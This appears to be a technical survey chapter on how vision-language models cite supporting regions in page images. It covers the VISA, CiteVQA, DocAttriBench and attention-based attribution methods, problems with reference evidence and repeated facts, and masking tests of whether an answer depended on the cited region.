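When the input is a set of page images, an answer with region citations points to the paragraph, table or figure that supports it. This is harder than marking evidence in a single photograph, because the system has to find the right page first, and a 40-page report can contain hundreds of paragraphs. In most systems, the model writes a page number and box coordinates. In more recent methods, the model quotes the passage, or the system reads the location from the model's attention weights.

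### Boxes on retrieved screenshots

*VISA* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the task of citing regions for systems that search a collection of screenshots before answering. A retriever picks the screenshots that best match the question. A vision-language model receives the question and these screenshots, then writes a short answer, the number of the screenshot that supports it, and the corners of a box around the supporting region. Another program draws the box for the user.

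Ma and colleagues built the training data from existing collections. For Wiki-VISA, they took questions whose answers people had already marked in Wikipedia articles, rendered each article as an image 980 pixels wide and up to 3,920 high, and boxed the passage, list or table containing the answer. For Paper-VISA, they took single pages of medical papers with boxes around the layout elements, chose one box per page, and had Qwen2-VL-72B write a question and answer about its content. Wiki-VISA has 87,000 training and 3,000 test questions, and Paper-VISA has 100,000 and 2,160.

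Without training on Wiki-VISA, Qwen2-VL-72B answered 60.4% of its questions correctly but placed only 1.5% of the boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters answered 65.2% correctly and placed 54.2% of the boxes with that much overlap. Learning to draw boxes lowered its answer accuracy only slightly, since the same model trained on Wiki-VISA answers alone reached 67.6%. On Paper-VISA, a fine-tuned model of the same size got 43.8% of the answers and 68.2% of the boxes right.

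In these tests, the model received only the correct screenshot. When it had to choose among three, box accuracy on the same Wiki-VISA questions fell to 37.7%. With a single screenshot, the model correctly boxed 75.6% of passages near the top of an article, 50.1% of those further down, and 36.8% of tables, lists and other non-passage content. Ma and colleagues examined 50 errors and found that 43 were boxes around the wrong part of the document and only four were slightly misplaced.

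The ability to place boxes transferred poorly to new layouts. A model trained on Wikipedia placed 27.8% of boxes correctly on medical papers, and one trained on papers placed 0.2% correctly on Wikipedia. Adding 60,000 examples from varied web pages to the papers raised accuracy on Wikipedia to 36.1%. The coordinate format also affected transfer. With positions written as fractions of the image size instead of pixels, the model trained on Wikipedia did slightly better on Wikipedia but placed only 0.1% of boxes correctly on papers.

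### A box for each step of reasoning

A single box at the end doesn't show how the model found the evidence. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Look as You Think*, trained a model to add a box and page number to each reasoning step that refers to something on a page. On the ferry page, the model might box the traffic chart when it identifies the chart, then the 2023 bar when it reads the value.

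Training had two stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote sample responses for 1,000 questions from each dataset. Liu and colleagues kept about 30% of them, after discarding wrong answers and correcting misplaced boxes by hand. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these samples, then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 5% of the VISA questions. The reward had separate parts for a correct answer, an accurate final box, the required format, and well-supported steps. The last part is

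$$R_{step} = \frac{\mathbf{1}[S \ge 0.3] + \mathbf{1}[I \le 0.5]}{2}\cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{acc} \ge 0.4]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. $S$ is the lowest similarity between any step's text and the crop inside its box, as measured by a separate model. $I$ is the highest IoU between any two boxes in the response, which discourages citing the same large region at every step. $R_{acc}$ is the reward for the answer. A response with a correct answer and well-matched crops gets 1, or 0.5 if two steps cite the same box. If the answer is wrong, the step reward is zero. This part of the training needs no reference boxes for the intermediate steps.

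Given one screenshot, the *Look as You Think* model placed 53.7% of its final boxes correctly on Wiki-VISA and 49.9% on Paper-VISA. Liu and colleagues report a large lead over VISA's 7-billion-parameter model on Wiki-VISA, where VISA scored 28.3% when they ran it. But the VISA paper reports 54.2%, so the two methods may be about equal there. VISA did better on Paper-VISA, with 62.2%. *Look as You Think*'s main advantage is that it needs far fewer training questions.

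Removing the step reward lowered the accuracy of the final boxes by only 2.1 to 4.2 points, depending on the test. The reward raised the score for the steps much more, but Liu and colleagues measure that score with the same function they use as the reward. A high step score can also accompany poor answers. In one variant, they removed the rewards for the answer and final box and gave step rewards even when the answer was wrong. On Wiki-VISA with three screenshots, the step score rose from 71.8 to 81.7 while answer accuracy fell from 64.5% to 31.7%.

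The model was also unreliable at detecting missing evidence. When none of the three screenshots contained the answer, it indicated this 84% of the time on medical papers but only 46% of the time on Wikipedia.

### CiteVQA and Strict Attributed Accuracy

Ma and colleagues built *CiteVQA* to test citations in whole documents. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging 40.6 pages. For 987 questions, the model receives one document. For 487, it receives several documents, only one of which contains the evidence. For the other 423, it must combine evidence from more than one document. About 70% of the crucial evidence is text, 22% is tables and 7% is images.

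"Crucial" evidence is any element without which a checking model could no longer answer the question, a procedure that the next section examines. The model under test writes its answer and follows each cited statement with a page number and a box around a complete paragraph, table, image or note. CiteVQA computes three scores from this output:

- **Recall** ($\mathrm{Rec}$) is the share of crucial elements that a predicted box on the same page matches with an IoU of at least 0.5.
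- **Relevance** ($\mathrm{Rel}$) is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 5, of how well crops of the cited regions support the answer.
- **Answer correctness** ($\mathrm{Ans}$) is a judge model's rating of the answer, also from 0 to 5.

Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) combines them for each question:

$$\mathrm{SAA} = \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Ans} \ge 4 \;\text{and}\; (\mathrm{Rel} \ge 4 \;\text{or}\; \mathrm{Rec} \ge 0.6)\big]$$

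A model can pass on evidence either by matching enough of the reference boxes or by getting a high relevance rating from the judge. Matching one of two crucial elements gives a recall of 0.5, which isn't enough, but matching two of three is. With a high relevance rating, a model can also pass using evidence outside the reference, such as the table on the ferry page.

The clause affects the results. Qwen3.6-Plus had an average recall of 7.7%, so at most 12.8% of its questions (7.7 divided by 0.6) can have reached a recall of 0.6. Its SAA was 17.5%, so at least a quarter of its passes depended on the judge.

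Ma and colleagues tested 20 models, and the table shows half of them. The relevance and answer columns are average ratings rescaled to 100. Page recall measures what share of the pages with crucial evidence the model cited.

| Model | Page recall | Recall | Relevance | Answer | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 87.9 | 66.0 | 83.6 | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 91.8 | 45.4 | 75.7 | 84.5 | 65.4 |
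| GPT-5.4 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 67.5 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 90.3 | 27.4 | 59.8 | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 64.4 | 28.5 | 54.9 | 81.3 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.3 | 18.2 | 56.6 | 71.5 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 57.8 | 11.3 | 35.3 | 72.3 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 49.1 | 11.6 | 35.0 | 69.8 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 49.9 | 7.7 | 25.0 | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.1 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 61.2 | 7.5 |

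The other ten had SAA scores between 6.2 and 19.1. These results date from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

A model's answer score is a poor guide to how well it cites. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus were within about a point of each other on answers, but their SAA scores were 76.0, 59.0 and 17.5. One question was about hourly rates under a contract's optional one-year extensions. GPT-5.4 gave the correct rates, including $170 for a technical lead in the first year, but cited a different price table showing $145.

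Ma and colleagues break down the failures by type, because the gap between the answer score and SAA isn't the rate of attribution hallucination. The answer score is an average rating, so 86 out of 100 doesn't mean that 86% of answers were correct. In 34.8% to 51.7% of failures, depending on the model, the answer was right but the citation was on the wrong page or element. Only 1.0% to 5.0% were imprecise boxes around the right element, and the rest were wrong answers. Ma and colleagues conclude that models cite the wrong evidence much more often than they draw an imprecise box around the right evidence.

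The breakdown doesn't fully justify that conclusion, because it counts a box that barely overlaps the evidence as a wrong element. A model that identified the right paragraph but wrote coordinates a few centimetres too low would fall into the same category as one that chose the wrong paragraph.

The prompt may also have caused some errors. One of its example boxes, apparently for the title of a table, is 14 units wide and 306 tall, which looks like a line of text with x and y swapped. A model that copied this pattern would put boxes in the wrong place even if it had located the evidence correctly. Gemini still scored high with this prompt.

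Image resolution affected citations more than answers. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8, but its SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8. Most open models received pages reduced to at most 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while the Gemini models received the original PDFs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the gap between open and closed models. Lower resolution can't explain Qwen3.6-Plus's low score, since that model received full-resolution pages.

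### Quoting the evidence instead of locating it

In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu and colleagues tested whether poor citations come from the coordinate format. They gave six open models the same pages and questions twice, changing only how the models had to cite their evidence. They used the 719 single-document questions from CiteVQA for which they could obtain the PDF and verify the evidence.

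In the coordinate version, the models followed CiteVQA's original prompt. In the other version, they wrote an answer and a list of verbatim quotes, quoting a caption, cell or note to cite a table or figure. A layout parser divided each document into a median of 388 blocks. An embedding model then converted each quote and each block's image into a list of numbers so that a program could measure their similarity.

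The program considers all pages and ignores any page number the model gives. If $S_{j,\ell}$ is the similarity between quote $j$ and block $\ell$, it chooses the assignment $\pi$ that maximises the total

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{j,\pi(j)}$$

without giving any block to more than one of the $m$ quotes. In an invented example, quote 1 has a similarity of 0.80 to a caption and 0.70 to a table, and quote 2 has 0.75 and 0.40. Both fit the caption best. Giving the caption to quote 1 and the table to quote 2 totals 1.20, while the reverse totals 1.45, so the program chooses the reverse. This rule prevents duplicate citations, but when two quotes come from the same table, it must send one of them elsewhere.

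With coordinates, recall was at most 8.1%. With quotes, it was between 25.9% and 46.9%. Liu and colleagues also measure attribution hallucination as the share of answers rated at least 4 that fail SAA:

$$\mathrm{AH} = P(\mathrm{SAA}=0 \mid \mathrm{Ans}\ge 4)$$

This rate fell from 82–97% to 39–65%. Answer scores changed by at most 2.3 points for five of the models. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.2 points, mainly on calculation questions, where the new format led it to answer without writing out the arithmetic.

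Quoting adds a parser and a retriever to the system, so the improvement doesn't come from the model alone. Liu and colleagues measured recall with different parts of the system removed or replaced, here over all 719 questions:

| Model | Coordinates | Coordinates moved to nearest block | Search with question | Search with question and answer | Quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
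| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3 | 5.0 | 27.6 | 37.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 32.5 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 | 6.5 | 29.1 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 42.8 | 44.5 |

Replacing each predicted box with the best-matching block on its page helped much less than using quotes, so the parser's neat boxes can't account for most of the improvement from quotes. Searching with the question alone helped far more than replacing the boxes, although each search returned only as many blocks as the model had cited. For Gemma-3-12B, this search found nearly as much evidence as the quotes. For Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the quotes added 17 to 19 points over the search.

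Adding the model's answer to the search text worked better than using the quotes for three of the six models. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that models express in language where their evidence is, even when they can't give its coordinates. But this search is post-hoc grounding, so a lucky guess could also retrieve the right paragraph.

The quotes are better evidence that the model read the passage, although many weren't verbatim. Only 14.9% to 40.0% matched the text of a block exactly, partly because some ran across two blocks. Searching with the quotes also turned up evidence that the other searches missed. If each question counts the better of the two results, adding the quote search to the question-and-answer search raises average recall by 11.1 points, compared with 2.4 points for adding the question-only search.

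Open models' low scores on CiteVQA are therefore largely due to the coordinate format, and perhaps also to the faulty examples in the benchmark's prompt, which Liu and colleagues kept. The format can work, since Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview reached a recall of 68.9% on single documents with coordinates. But it isn't the only problem, because even when the open models used quotes instead, at least 38% of their correct answers came without adequate evidence.

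### Training without labelled regions

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to choose better quotes, using questions with reference answers but no reference regions. For each response, a judge model received the question, both answers and crops of the retrieved blocks. It rated answer correctness ($a$), the relevance of the evidence ($e_{rel}$) and how much of the needed information the crops covered ($e_{cov}$), each from 0 to 5. The reward was

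$$r = \frac{a}{5}\cdot\frac{e_{rel}+e_{cov}}{10}$$

A perfect answer with relevance 4 and coverage 2 gets 0.6, while an answer rated 1 with perfect evidence gets 0.2. The judge sees the crops instead of the quotes, so a convincing quote that retrieves the wrong block scores low.

Training on 1,584 questions raised SAA from 22.4 to 33.8 and recall from 39.9% to 51.3%, and reduced the rate of attribution hallucination from 41.2% to 28.4%. However, the trained model cited an average of 4.6 regions per response, up from 2.1, and precision fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When Liu and colleagues limited the trained model to the original number of citations, its recall was about 31%, lower than before training.

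At least some of the extra citations were relevant, since a separate judge gave the trained model's evidence higher relevance ratings. A stricter version of SAA, which requires this judge's approval and ignores recall, also rose, from 19.1 to 27.4. But the model improved mainly by citing more regions, which gives a person more to check. The result comes from one training run on one model.

In most of the remaining failures, the model doesn't quote the necessary evidence. Before training, the system recovered about 35% of the necessary elements. For another 16%, the correct block was among the five best matches for some quote, but the system chose a different one. The other 49% weren't among the top five for any quote, in some cases because the parser had no block that fitted the reference box.

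Figures were the hardest to cite, because a model can quote a caption but not the shape of a line. For example, one question was about the colours and shapes of markers in a chart. The model described the chart instead of quoting text, and the retriever returned a heading on the previous page. Across all figures, recall was 9.9% before training and 19.7% after.

The system also returns a block for every quote, even one the model has made up. Rejecting weak matches can reduce this problem. For Qwen3.5-27B, keeping only the 20% of citations with the highest similarity raised precision from 30.6% to 43.6%.

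### Reading the source from attention weights

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) locates evidence without prompting the model to write a citation. A language model contains many attention heads, which each assign weights to earlier tokens as the model processes a new one. Some heads put much of their weight on the part of a document that contains the answer. The method uses eight of the 1,536 heads in Qwen3-VL-30B.

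Tran and colleagues used 90 questions with known evidence to find these attention heads. They ran each document through the model twice, the second time with the evidence replaced by text or an image of the same size from another document. If a head's attention to that position drops sharply, the head responds to the content and not just its position in the document. Repeating the selection with only 30 questions changed the results by at most 1.3 points.

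The model then processes a document, a question and an existing answer once, without generating any text. A program averages the attention from the question and answer words across the eight heads. It scores each image and each stretch of 144 text tokens, and cites those that receive enough attention, all without changing the model's weights.

Tran and colleagues tested this on 608 questions about long PDFs and report F1 scores, here multiplied by 100:

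| Method, all with Qwen3-VL-30B | Text evidence | Image evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite | 48.5 | 61.7 | 49.3 |
| Asking it to cite numbered blocks (MAVIS) | 76.4 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| Attention from eight heads | 59.6 | 77.6 | 58.2 |

Attention was clearly better for images, but numbered blocks were better for text. On three other open models, attention beat ordinary prompting in most comparisons and was at most 2.1 points behind in the rest. On Qwen3-VL-30B, attention took 2.2 seconds per question, compared with 15.7 for prompting.

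The method needs access to the model's weights, which rules out most hosted models. It cites stretches of text and whole images, so it can identify a chart but can't draw a box around one bar in it. Because the program supplies the answer, the attention weights show which parts of the document the model connects with that answer, not necessarily how a model first produced it. Tran and colleagues say that the method doesn't fully explain how the model generates answers.

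### Choosing a method for a document type

For contracts, reports and other documents that are mostly text, quotes are the best starting point with an open model. The builder has to parse and embed each document only once and can reuse the result for every question. This takes about half a minute of GPU time for a typical document. If the PDF contains machine-readable text, a program can also check whether the quoted words appear in it. If the model can reliably choose from numbered blocks, that may be simpler than quoting.

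Quotes work nearly as well for tables as for text, with recalls of 35.4% and 38.1% respectively in the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. But the system returns the whole table, so marking one row takes a further step. Scanned documents don't seem to be a particular problem, because the retriever compares quotes with images of the blocks. The evidence is thin, though, since only 82 of Liu and colleagues' questions involved documents with little machine-readable text.

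Charts, diagrams and photographs need a different method. If citing a whole figure is precise enough and the model's weights are available, using the model's attention is a good choice. To cite part of a figure, the model has to write coordinates, which is worth doing only if it has proved accurate on similar pages. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview's SAA was 85.0 on academic and technical documents, but no model exceeded 63.3 on newspapers, magazines and similar publications, which have less regular layouts.

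VISA shows that even a small model can learn to write useful coordinates for screenshots of web pages. The model's training set should include the layouts it will encounter in use, because VISA's model trained on papers did badly on Wikipedia.

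## Deciding which region counts as the right evidence

A model that identifies valid evidence can still get a low localization score if the reference evidence is faulty. Benchmark designers have to decide where the evidence for an answer begins and ends, and which region to mark when several would support the answer.

### Boxes drawn by hand

For *ViDoRe V3*, Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) asked people with domain knowledge to draw boxes around whatever supported the answer to a question about a collection of documents. Where two or three people had labelled the same page for the same question, the researchers merged each person's boxes into one zone and compared the zones pixel by pixel. The average intersection over union (IoU) was 0.50. Ma and colleagues cite this figure as a reason to avoid hand-drawn boxes in *CiteVQA*.

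With an average IoU of 0.50, agreement between pairs of zones probably ranged from almost none to almost complete. Loison and colleagues also report an average F1 of 0.60, where F1 is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The average F1 would be 0.67 if every pair had an IoU of 0.50, and about 0.61 if the IoUs were spread evenly from 0 to 1. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, one careful annotator would often fail when scored against another.

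According to Loison and colleagues, the annotators usually agreed on the relevant content but differed in how much of its surroundings to include. On the ferry page, one person might box the 2023 bar with its labels (40 by 240 pixels), and another might box the whole chart (400 by 300). Both boxes contain the answer, but their IoU is 9,600 / 120,000, or 0.08. People agree much more closely when the target has a visible edge. In *MedSPOT* (2026), annotators who marked buttons and other interface elements in medical software reached a mean IoU of 0.874.

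To allow for differences between annotators, Loison and colleagues score a model against each one separately and keep the highest F1. Even so, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 0.089 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.065. Both models drew no box on about six in ten of the pages where people had drawn one, so disagreement over box size can't explain scores this low.

Strict rules can make hand-drawn boxes more consistent. *SciEGQA* had annotators divide each page into regions before anyone wrote a question, so they couldn't fit a box to a particular answer. Each region had to contain everything needed to understand it and nothing else, so a figure's region included its caption, and a table's included its title and notes. Annotators left out fragments that made no sense alone, such as part of a paragraph that continued on the next page. Two people annotated each paper, and a third decided whenever their boxes had an IoU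 below 0.9. Experts then wrote questions and selected the regions needed to answer them. The work took 12 annotators and 24 experts for 80 papers.

### Boxes fixed by a parser

Ma and colleagues use a layout parser for *CiteVQA* because it draws nearly the same boxes each time it processes a document. This removes disagreement between annotators, but the boundaries still depend on a convention. *CiteVQA* treats a table's caption and notes as separate elements, while *SciEGQA* includes them in the table's region. If a table is 200 pixels tall and its title and notes add 220 pixels at the same width, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.48, and a model that follows one convention would fail under the other.

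A parser also can't identify which element contains the evidence. Paper-VISA avoids this problem by choosing an element first and having a model write a question about it. But *DocAttriBench* inspected 100 Paper-VISA examples and found 23 in which the box didn't match the question and answer. If the test set has the same error rate, a model that always cited the right region would score only about 77%.

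### Choosing the evidence by masking

For *CiteVQA*, an AI agent first collects the elements that together support an answer, 2.57 on average. A program then masks one element at a time and asks a strong model the question again. If the model can no longer answer correctly, the element counts as crucial. Ma and colleagues discard questions with no crucial element.

This procedure handles repeated facts poorly. If the package contains both the ferry chart and the table that repeats its figures, masking either one leaves the other, so neither counts as crucial. If the agent collected only the chart, the chart counts as crucial and the table is missing from the reference. Experts who audited 200 questions rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average, but they were asked to rate how well it supported the answer, not whether another passage would have done as well. *CiteVQA*'s main score reduces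 the problem by also accepting evidence that a judge model rates as relevant.

*DocAttriBench*, published in September 2026, measures how much less likely the known answer becomes when a program masks an element. Let the answer have $N$ tokens, and let $p_k(I)$ be the probability that the model gives the $k$-th token, given the page image $I$ and the tokens before it. The average negative log-probability of the answer is

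$$L(I) = -\frac{\ln p_1(I) + \dots + \ln p_N(I)}{N}$$

It is low when the model finds the answer likely. If $I_Q$ is the same page with element $Q$ masked, the element's score is

$$\Delta_Q = L(I_Q) - L(I)$$

An element's score is the rise in the logarithm of the answer's perplexity when that element is masked. Perplexity is a standard measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, and its logarithm is the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities. Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Their negative logarithms are 0.105 and 0.223, which average 0.16. With the chart masked, the probabilities fall to 0.3 and 0.2, and the average rises to 1.41. The chart's score is 1.24 (from unrounded values). The program scores every element on the page this way and selects the one with the highest score.

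The program then discards a question if the highest score is below 0.1, which corresponds to a fall of about 10% in the typical token probability, or if the two best elements score within 0.1 of each other. These filters are meant to remove cases where the page repeats the fact, where the answer needs several regions, or where the page doesn't contain the answer. When a source dataset already has a box, the program keeps that box if its score passes the threshold. The resulting dataset has 295,554 questions about 237,418 page images from eight existing collections, with 10,535 questions reserved for testing.

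To check the automatic choices, three annotators marked every valid region in 100 examples from each source. For DocVQA, a set of scanned documents, 98.9% of the automatic choices that passed the filters matched one of these regions, or 88.0% if examples with a hallucinated answer count as wrong. The stricter figure for LongDocURL, a set of questions about long PDFs, was 74.6%.

A second check used 1,600 test examples. Masking the selected element made the answer less likely for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 98.8% of them, but this was almost inevitable because the filters used the same model's probabilities. The result for InternVL2.5-8B is more informative because that model had no part in building the dataset. Masking the element made the answer less likely in 88.9% of cases and roughly halved the typical token probability, while masking a random region of the same size lowered that probability by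 about 16%. When everything except the element was masked, the answer was slightly more likely than with the full page.

*DocAttriBench* counts a reply as correct only if the answer and the box both score above 0.5. Of sixteen existing models, Qwen3-VL-32B did best with 25.4%, followed by the VISA model with 24.3%. None of the others exceeded 9.4%. Training on the new data raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 9.4% to 37.0%, although its answers became less accurate on four of the seven test sets. The model may owe part of this gain to learning where the parser draws its boundaries, since the same pipeline selected the boxes for training and testing.

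### Facts that appear more than once

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often long documents repeat the evidence for an answer. One example question is about the largest percentage of voters to report more mudslinging than in earlier elections. The reference is a chart on page 7 that shows 92%. The same figure also appears in the text on page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. A model that cites page 34 has given good evidence, but a benchmark with one reference region would count that citation as wrong.

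An October 2026 study breaks each answer into the facts it requires. A region is an instance of a fact if it establishes the fact by itself. Any instance outside the reference is a copy. A strict copy must give the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" is only a loose copy of 33%.

In a test sample from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long PDFs, 30 of 154 questions (19.5%, 95% confidence interval 14.0% to 26.4%) had a strict copy of a needed fact outside the reference evidence. More than half of these 30 had a copy in a different form, usually a sentence that repeated a value from a chart. When Yuan and colleagues added an earlier sample of 54 usable questions, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had copies, but only one of 24 about tutorial slides did. On MMDocRAG, where models choose their evidence from 15 retrieved passages and images, a candidate outside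 the reference established a needed fact by itself in 28.1% of 196 questions.

An AI model, Claude, labelled the questions following a written protocol. Two people independently rechecked 60 of them without seeing its labels. They confirmed all 15 MMLongBench-Doc questions that Claude had labelled as having strict copies, and 13 of the 15 from MMDocRAG. In each benchmark, they also found copies in two of the 15 questions that Claude had labelled as having none. Correcting for these errors raises the rates to about a third on both benchmarks, but the correction is imprecise because it depends on so few questions.

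### Scoring against a set of regions

Yuan and colleagues propose replacing the single reference with an evidence set for each fact, which contains the reference instances and all strict copies. Any one region in the set is enough, whereas the sets in *SciEGQA* list regions that a question needs together.

Suppose someone asks how much ferry traffic grew from 2021 to 2023. The answer needs the 2021 total, which appears in a chart and a table, and the 2023 total, which appears in both of those and in a sentence. A complete citation needs one region for each total, so there are six ways to cite the evidence without citing either total twice. A benchmark that accepts only the two bars in the chart would reject the other five correct citations.

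Copies also affect retrieval scores. On 46 questions with a copy on another page, BM25, a standard word-matching search, ranked a reference page first 19.6% of the time. Accepting any page in the evidence set raised this to 43.5%. The same change raised the score of ColQwen2, which searches page images, from 43.5% to 56.5%.

Yuan and colleagues rescored the citations in the published outputs of 91 systems on 200 MMDocRAG questions. Among the 65 systems with an original F1 of at least 0.5, crediting copies reversed the order of 11.4% of pairs. GPT-4.1 stayed first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B rose from 20th to 4th. About four in ten of the reversed pairs had original scores less than 0.01 apart.

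Most of the change comes from how the benchmark treats omissions. Suppose the reference lists two passages that give the same figure. A system that cites only one has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, while a system that cites both has an F1 of 1.00. With evidence sets, both systems have an F1 of 1.00. The original score therefore favoured systems that cited many passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited about five per question, compared with about two for the fine-tuned Qwen models.

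Finding the copies automatically is difficult. Yuan and colleagues matched passages by their numbers and quoted phrases, but human reviewers judged only 21% of the matches correct, because a figure such as 41% can refer to many things. Used as a judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 78% precision but found only 58% of the valid links between passages and facts. Builders can still use a model to propose copies if people check them.

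### Three questions about masking

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions that people often confuse when they interpret a masking test:

- Is this region necessary for the answer?
- Does the answer depend on this fact?
- Which instance of the fact did the model read?

Masking one region tests whether a model needs that region to answer. If a chart and a ferry table both show the 2021 total, the model can still give the total with the chart masked, so the chart isn't necessary. This doesn't show that the answer came from the model's memory or that the chart is poor evidence. Testing whether the model needs to see the fact at all requires masking every instance of it, which Yuan and colleagues call set-level masking.

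They compared the two tests on inputs of six pages that always included a copy. The table shows how many initially correct answers remained correct:

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct, reference masked (%) | Still correct, every instance masked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2 | 31.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76.0 | 20.0 |

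For Qwen2.5-VL, 25 of 29 answers survived when only the reference region was masked, but only nine survived when every known instance of the fact was masked. The other 16, or 55% of the 29, depended on the fact even though they didn't need the reference region. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for that share is 37% to 75%. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, depending on the model, so the loss of visible text can't explain the difference.

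The masks didn't always remove the fact, because some values remained visible in a logo or picture and others appeared in places the text search had missed. In a control test on facts thought to have no copy, more answers from InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol survived than the limit Yuan and colleagues had set beforehand allowed. The copies left unmasked make the gap between the two tests look smaller, because an answer that survives both tests counts as independent of the fact.

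Set-level masking can also work without human annotation. A vision-language model writes out the fact that a region provides, a program searches the document for possible copies, and the model checks each one. In an initial count, this method found only 47% of the pages with copies. But testing an answer only requires masking the copies that the answering model was given, and the program found at least one for 21 of Qwen2.5-VL's 29 answers. The share of answers that survived masking fell from 86.2% to 37.9%, compared with 24.1% when the program masked every text block containing an annotated instance. Masking every block that contained a matching number or phrase lowered survival to 20.7%, but covered three times the area and disturbed more unrelated answers.

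The same problem affects which questions end up in *DocAttriBench*. Of the single-page MMLongBench-Doc questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it includes 68% of those without a copy and 37% of those with one. They didn't have the filtering records, so they can't show that the filters caused the gap. Its boxes are mostly good, but its scores are less informative about documents with repeated content, such as financial reports.

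### Which copy the model read

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes many random combinations of passages rather than one passage at a time. For each combination, it records how likely the model still is to give its original answer. It then fits a linear model that gives every passage a weight, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A high weight means the answer tends to be more likely when the passage is present.

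Copies of the same evidence split this weight. Suppose two passages state the same fact, each combination includes each passage with a probability of one half, and the model answers correctly whenever it has at least one. Adding the first passage helps only when the second is missing, which is half the time, so each passage gets a weight of about 0.5 instead of the 1 a single source would get. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their six-page inputs, the reference passage received about a third of its usual score if there were copies, and all the instances together received about as much as a single source normally would.

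Neither method can answer the third question. Suppose two models are asked for the 2021 ferry total, which appears in the chart and the table. One model reads the chart and turns to the table only if the chart is missing, and the other does the reverse:

| What is masked | Chart-first model | Table-first model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right, from the chart | Right, from the table |
| Chart | Right, from the table | Right, from the table |
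| Table | Right, from the chart | Right, from the chart |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong |

The two models give the same answer as each other with or without a mask, so ContextCite would give them the same weights. They read different regions only when nothing is masked. If both then cite the chart, only the chart-first model's citation is faithful. Even if masking the chart lowered the probability of the answer more than masking the table did, that would show how the model performs without each region, not which one it used when it had both.

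Scoring support doesn't require knowing whether the model used the chart or the table, because both establish the total. The distinction matters for anyone who presents the cited region as the place where the model found its answer.

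## Testing whether the answer depended on the cited region

When a fact appears only once in an image, a masking test can come closer to showing whether the model relied on the region it cites. Suppose a photograph shows a ferry with the number 47 painted once on its hull. Asked for the number, the model answers 47 and draws a box around it. Once the number is covered, the model can't read it from a second copy elsewhere in the image, as it could in many documents.

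### The procedure

1. Record the answer, the cited region and, if the software reports it, the probability of the answer.
2. Mask the cited region and ask the same question again.
3. Go back to the original image, mask an equal area elsewhere as a control, and ask again.
4. Show only the cited region and ask again.
5. Swap the region's content, for instance by painting 52 over 47, and ask again.

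Masking the cited number tests whether the model needs it to answer. Masking a different region as a control shows how much of the effect comes from damaging the picture at all. The control region should be comparable to the cited one, so empty sky is a poor control for lettering. Several controls are safer than one, since any single control might hide something important.

Showing the model only the cited region tests whether that region is enough for it to repeat its answer. Replacing the number in the region with 52 is the most demanding test, because a model that reads the number should then answer 52. If the number is only removed, the model might give any answer.

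Each request has to start a new conversation, because otherwise the model can repeat 47 from its earlier reply. It also helps to ask for a region every time. If the model still answers 47 with the hull number masked and now boxes a lifebuoy, the tester has probably missed a copy of the number on the lifebuoy.

To put a number on the result, let $p(I)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer for the image $I$. Let $I_R$ be the image with the cited region masked and $I_C$ the image with the control masked. The contrast is

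$$D = \big[p(I) - p(I_R)\big] - \big[p(I) - p(I_C)\big]$$

Suppose the probability of 47 is 0.92 for the original photograph, 0.10 with the number masked and 0.88 with the control masked. The probability falls by 0.82 with the first mask and 0.04 with the second, so the contrast is 0.78. If it had dropped to 0.10 under both masks, the contrast would be zero, and the fall of 0.82 would not show that the answer depended on the hull number in particular.

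The calculation uses the probability of the model's original answer even if that answer is wrong, because a model that misreads the number as 41 may depend on the region just as much as one that reads it correctly. If a hosted model doesn't report probabilities, a tester can ask each version of the question 20 times and use the share of replies that match the original answer.

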